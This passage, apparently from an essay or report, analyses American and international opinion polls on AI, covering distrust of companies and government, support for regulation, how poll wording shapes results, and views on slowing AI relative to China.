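Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, 59 per cent distrusted companies to handle AI responsibly and 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate it. These figures add up to 126 per cent, so at least 26 per cent must distrust both. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in a CBS poll of 2,064 adults in May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately.

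Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but majorities of both Republicans (61 per cent) and Democrats (74 per cent) wanted more regulation. A University of Southern California survey, which Millman describes in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), also found that most people favoured more regulation and that people in both parties distrusted big technology companies.

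People may want rules from a government they distrust because they prefer imperfect rules to none. They may also want someone other than the government to apply them. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. The Accord's outside auditors partly fit that preference, but the Accord is not binding, and 86 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards.

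So far this opinion has put little pressure on companies or politicians. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, despite widespread distrust of the companies that make them. Navigator found that people increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Few thought either party was better on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Politicians who ignore voters' views on AI may therefore lose few votes to the other party.

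### How wording changes the answer

In February, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right, 2 per cent said too slowly and 16 per cent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll eight months later, 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The two polls are hard to compare because Pew's "not sure" answer attracted people whom AP-NORC's question apparently pushed towards an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 75 per cent thought AI was moving too fast in Pew's poll and about 65 per cent in AP-NORC's. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The headline figures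 from the three polls rise and then fall, but opinion may not have changed that way.

How a question describes a danger matters even more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems might threaten human survival, while in the ABC poll, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. These results are compatible, because a person can worry about something they think is unlikely.

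Poll results can also depend on how the possible answers are listed. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, and 61 per cent chose some part of government, according to its report *Voters say go slow on AI development*. That support was split between state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) and the president (11 per cent), so the technology industry itself was the most common single answer, at 28 per cent. The reported answers did not include independent experts, whom people in Navigator's poll trusted most.

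Advocacy groups can get poll results that support their cause without putting anything false in the questions. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between moving as fast as possible and a "careful controlled approach", which it described as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. People can easily hold that opinion and also worry about China overtaking the United States, as most voters did in a survey that TechNet, an industry group, commissioned a year later (RCR Wireless, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025).

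### Careful, but still ahead of China

Most Americans want to slow AI down without falling behind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent said safety should come before leading in innovation, and 69 per cent said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least half of respondents held both views. In the September CBS poll, most people also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

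In July and August 2025, University of Maryland researchers gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against regulating AI. Between 59 and 69 per cent agreed with arguments against it, such as that it would stifle innovation, and between 77 and 84 per cent agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance, so many people must have agreed with arguments on both sides. When asked about specific policies, 79 per cent of all respondents and 84 per cent of Republicans supported government certification of AI.

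Most people favour caution when asked to choose between it and staying ahead of other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development was more important than keeping the United States ahead, and 23 per cent chose keeping the United States ahead. In the Fox poll, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

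There is less agreement on how much to slow down. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad one. Quinnipiac, which offered more choices, found that 30 per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, 47 per cent to slow it for the same purpose, 14 per cent to keep the present pace and 5 per cent to go faster. A temporary pause to assess safety is easier to support than a permanent stop, which may explain why 30 per cent chose the pause while very few in the CBS poll would stop altogether.

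None of these questions specified that China would continue at full speed. Someone who chose safety over the American lead may have assumed that the lead would survive, as Amodei does, or that China would slow down too. The polls are therefore better evidence of support for his kind of pacing, which tries to keep the United States ahead, than for stopping unilaterally. To measure support for slowing down even if China does not, a pollster would have to state how far ahead China might get and ask whether people would accept that.

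### Opinion outside the United States

In June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed that year, including South Korea, where 16 per cent were more concerned than excited. Pew also found that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans.

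In Britain, too, 72 per cent of about 3,500 people surveyed in late 2024 said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. Two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, conducted the survey.

The polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries about AI in 2024, including China, which Pew's survey did not cover. In China, 83 per cent said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the general population. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

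The Ipsos question was also about products, so it does not show that Chinese people trust companies to regulate themselves. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. A Chinese respondent who feels comfortable with AI may be relying on the state to control the companies. Most Americans want their government to do this too, but doubt that it can.
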